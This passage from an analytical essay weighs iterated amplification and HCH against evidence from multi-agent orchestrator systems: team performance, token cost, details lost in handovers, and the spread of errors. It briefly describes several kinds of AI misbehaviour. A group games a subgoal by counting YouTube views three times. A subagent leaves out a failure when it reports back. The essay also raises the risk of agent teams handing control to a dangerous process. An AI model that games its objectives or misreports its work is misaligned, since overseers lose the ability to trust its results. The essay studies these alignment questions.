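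Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, describes Christiano's proposal as an independent discovery of the loop of search and imitation that trained AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Ord suggests that developers could do the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training it to give the conclusions directly, and repeating the process.

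This is a fair account of how ability might grow, which is Ord's concern, and Ord adds that progress may level off quickly. But amplification's case for safety does not necessarily carry over to a model trained this way. AlphaGo Zero learned to evaluate positions from who won the game, whereas a model that imitates its own long reasoning has no such result to learn from and no trusted person to set the standard. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* calls it a common misconception that Christiano's plan consists only of running a model for longer and imitating the result, as with AlphaGo Zero. That description leaves out the steps meant to keep the model aligned, such as inspecting its reasoning.

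AlphaGo Zero, the best-known success of this loop, also gives a reason for caution about claim 5, because the trained network kept only part of the ability of the system it imitated. The final program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, but the network alone had only 3,055, roughly that of a human professional. By the usual formula for such ratings, the network would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program.

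### Inferences from teams that fail or cost too much

A single agent often matches a team on the same budget, which could be mistaken for evidence that splitting tasks doesn't work. *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination*, an essay by lambpetros, cites a University of British Columbia study that turned many multi-agent systems into single agents with "skills", instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The single agents used 53.7 percent fewer tokens and took 49.5 percent less time, with output of about the same quality. The essay concludes that in many products built on one model, multiple agents are a temporary way around technical limits.

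That is reasonable advice for products, whose makers pay for every token. It would count against amplification only if the group had to be efficient and a tree's workers, like the single agent, had a context long enough for the whole task. Christiano and colleagues ask only that the group do better than one copy, and HCH gives no worker a context that long. The comparison therefore can't show whether workers with shorter contexts could succeed by splitting the task, but it does raise the question of whether strong models need to split tasks at all.

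A team that does worse than a single agent despite a larger budget is a more serious problem. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models short lists of facts to find on the web, such as the publication years of five books. Either a single agent did the searching, or an orchestrator had to delegate it to copies of itself. The team did worse in 21 of 32 combinations of model and task, better in 10 and equally well in one, even though it was allowed up to twice as many searches. This is evidence against claim 1 for one arrangement and one kind of task. The lists were short enough for a single agent to handle, so the team probably had little to gain from separate contexts.

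Teams also tend to do badly when each step depends on the previous one. Anthropic considers them a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, and it later found in an experiment with swarms that coordination was much harder when agents relied on each other's work. This doesn't mean HCH would fail at sequential tasks, because its copies can work one after another. Orchestrators can work this way too. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, describes sessions in which the main agent sends out successive waves of subagents.

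The amount one worker has to pass on to the next matters more than the order of the work. In the permutation puzzle, the handover is a single number, but in a software project the next worker may first have to understand thousands of lines of code. Poor results on sequential work are therefore a warning about tasks like software, where a short-lived worker can spend all its time catching up.

Each round of training runs only one level of the tree, because X stands in for everything below, so the size of the full tree is also not a valid objection to iterated amplification. Even a tree six layers deep can have more than a million members, all working on one question, and running all of it in training would take too much computing. In the puzzle experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed between 3 and 10 calls to X and to H′ for each training example, and X then trained on that example about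 ten times. Producing an example therefore took about as much computing as learning from it, which is why the method used roughly twice as much computing per question as ordinary training.

Orchestrators, by contrast, use tokens at every level each time somebody runs them. By Anthropic's figures, a team uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. If each additional level multiplied token use by the same factor, six levels would use nearly 2,800 times as many tokens as one agent.

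Even one level can be expensive if the questions are large. Learning the puzzles took tens of millions of examples. If each example cost as much as Carlini's compiler, ten million would cost $200 billion. A model that already knows a lot should need far fewer examples, but nobody knows how many. It is therefore fair to object to the price of a training example, but not to the size of the tree.

The last of the seven inferences is that amplification must be unsafe because teams of well-behaved agents sometimes behave badly. This would be right if amplification relied on good members always forming a good group, but its supporters have long denied that this always happens. In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a group tries to increase YouTube's revenue. Some members propose increasing views as a subgoal, and others, who don't understand what the views are for, achieve it by counting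 every view three times. The FAQ calls it an open question how to increase ability while keeping good intentions.

The guide also predicts that a well-meant instruction will become badly distorted after a hundred layers of delegation. An instruction that survived each handover 99 percent of the time would survive a hundred handovers only about 37 percent of the time. Christiano therefore wants workers to be extremely cautious about whether they are really helping, and to ask whenever they are unsure what the person in charge would approve of.

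Saunders warned against a similar misreading, in which HCH is a crowd of people hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. On this reading, HCH is safe because every worker means well, reasons like a human and writes messages that others can monitor. Saunders considers this incomplete, since such a crowd might still hand control to a dangerous process by accident. He prefers to imagine safety researchers first writing a manual on how to split questions, testing it on many people, and having the workers follow it. Wei Dai objected that this gives up part of the method's appeal, because the researchers would again have to foresee every serious problem themselves, and Saunders partly agreed.

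An ordinary agent team is like the hired crowd, so its misconduct is good evidence against relying on good intentions alone. It is weaker evidence against relying on workers with a well-tested manual, and the sepsis teams became safer on average when their manager first wrote a safety document. But nobody has written a manual for HCH, so supporters of amplification can't yet use one to explain away the failures of agent teams.

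### What one result shows about each claim

A result supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. In terms of odds,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, however impressive the result is. Anthropic's 90.2 percent gain is a useful test case because it persuaded Willison and because Epoch AI relies on it.

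The result supports claim 1. If coordinated copies couldn't beat one copy, a gain this large would be surprising. Suppose the gain had a 60 percent chance of occurring if claim 1 is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. Observing it would then triple the odds in favor of claim 1. The chance of seeing the gain if claim 1 is false can't be close to zero, because the team mixed two different models. The result also covers only one generation of models, on tasks that suit parallel search.

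The other four claims could all be false without affecting the result:

| Claim | What would happen if it were false | Why the 90.2 percent gain could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 2, no low ceiling | Adding more capped workers would soon stop helping | Every agent could take in up to 200,000 tokens |
| 3, preserved intentions | Good members would form a group with bad aims | The scores measured research ability, and listing board members offers little opportunity for harm |
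| 4, usable supervision | Training on the group's judgment would not produce a stronger model | The comparison did not involve training on the group's judgment |
| 5, faithful distillation | A model that imitated the group would lose its ability or intentions | No model learned to imitate the group |

If Anthropic had found no gain at all, these four claims would likewise be as probable as before.

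Apart from the score, Anthropic's account contains a little evidence on claim 4. According to Willison's summary, a language model worked well as a judge of the answers, but human evaluation remained essential. Human testers noticed that early agents chose web pages designed to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Anthropic then added guidance on the quality of sources. The agents' own judgment had missed a fault that people could still see, and people may not see such faults once the work is too hard for them to check.

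### What orchestrators can measure

Amplification and orchestration share several steps that researchers can study directly. In both, someone has to write a subtask for a worker who hasn't seen the rest of the task, include whatever the worker needs, and evaluate the reply.

Models still often fail at the first of these steps. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing instructions for the members of a team. In one task with two similar pieces of information, the models sent each one to members who had no use for it about a quarter of the time (23.7 and 26.6 percent). They also left out background that a member needed, and sometimes put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself. A person in an HCH tree could also forget what the reader doesn't know. This mistake matters most late in amplification, when copies of X may take over the splitting.

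*AppSci-Bench* (2026) distinguishes details lost in a handover from other mistakes. Its orchestrator passes work to a coding subagent, which has access only to the orchestrator's message and the shared files. Suppose the program fails because it uses the wrong name for a data field. Either the orchestrator never found the right name, or it found it but didn't pass it on, or the subagent received the name and made a mistake anyway. One program for reviewing contracts looked for the contract under three wrong names, so it never read the contract.

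In 29 of 292 programs, or 9.9 percent, the orchestrator failed to pass on a detail it knew. This is a minimum, because a detail that arrived after the subagent had written the code counts as the subagent's mistake. Most of these failures occurred on compliance tasks, where the affected programs scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

Suppose one split in ten leaves out something essential. In a tree with ten helpers per worker and three layers below the top, 111 of the 1,111 workers split a question, so about 11 splits would be faulty. A fault near the bottom might hardly matter, but one at the top could spoil the whole answer.

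Stojanovska and colleagues found that delegation did more damage when the orchestrator was ignorant of the subject. They compared facts from before the models' training data ended with facts from afterwards. The average share of correct answers was:

| Arrangement | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without web access | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web access | 0.77 | 0.75 |
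| Orchestrator that may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Compulsory delegation did not lower scores on average with older facts, but it lowered them by 9 points with newer ones, even though the subagents could search the web just as the single agent could. The transcripts show that this happened because orchestrators often added details to their requests, and many of these details were wrong when the facts were new. For example, one orchestrator needed the publication year of a book called *The Calamity Club* but asked its subagent about a film.

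The orchestrator could also reject a correct answer or never receive a useful warning. A subagent found that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator thought it was 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong. Another subagent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visits. It didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

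These orchestrators knew less than their subagents had found, so they resemble H late in amplification. H might also base a question on a false belief, or reject a correct answer because it seemed wrong. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little. *AOrchestra* (2026) builds more of the exchange into the system. Its orchestrator selects the background each subagent receives, and a failed subagent returns error messages with its summary.

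To study how errors spread, researchers could plant a false report low in a team's hierarchy and record how far up it gets. They would need tasks whose parts depend on each other. Searching software for security flaws, as the swarm did in Anthropic's experiment, wouldn't suit this test because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't undermine the other agents' work. Comparing a dull false report with an alarming one would also test Wentworth's worry that the most persuasive messages travel furthest.

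There is less evidence about depth. Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, reports that accuracy peaks early and then declines as more agents join a task, but that finding is about the number of agents, not levels. In the recursive systems researchers have tested, going from one level of calls to three helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Models may also make little use of depth when delegation is optional. O'Connor's agents could delegate in programming tasks but tried it only twice, and it probably did harm both times. Instructing them to delegate didn't help.

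An experiment on depth should therefore set the number of levels and keep the model, the tools and the total number of calls the same. To test claim 2, it would also have to cap every worker, including the one at the top. To imitate iterated amplification, it would have to train the model to learn from the group after each level, so that three levels of calls become three rounds of training.
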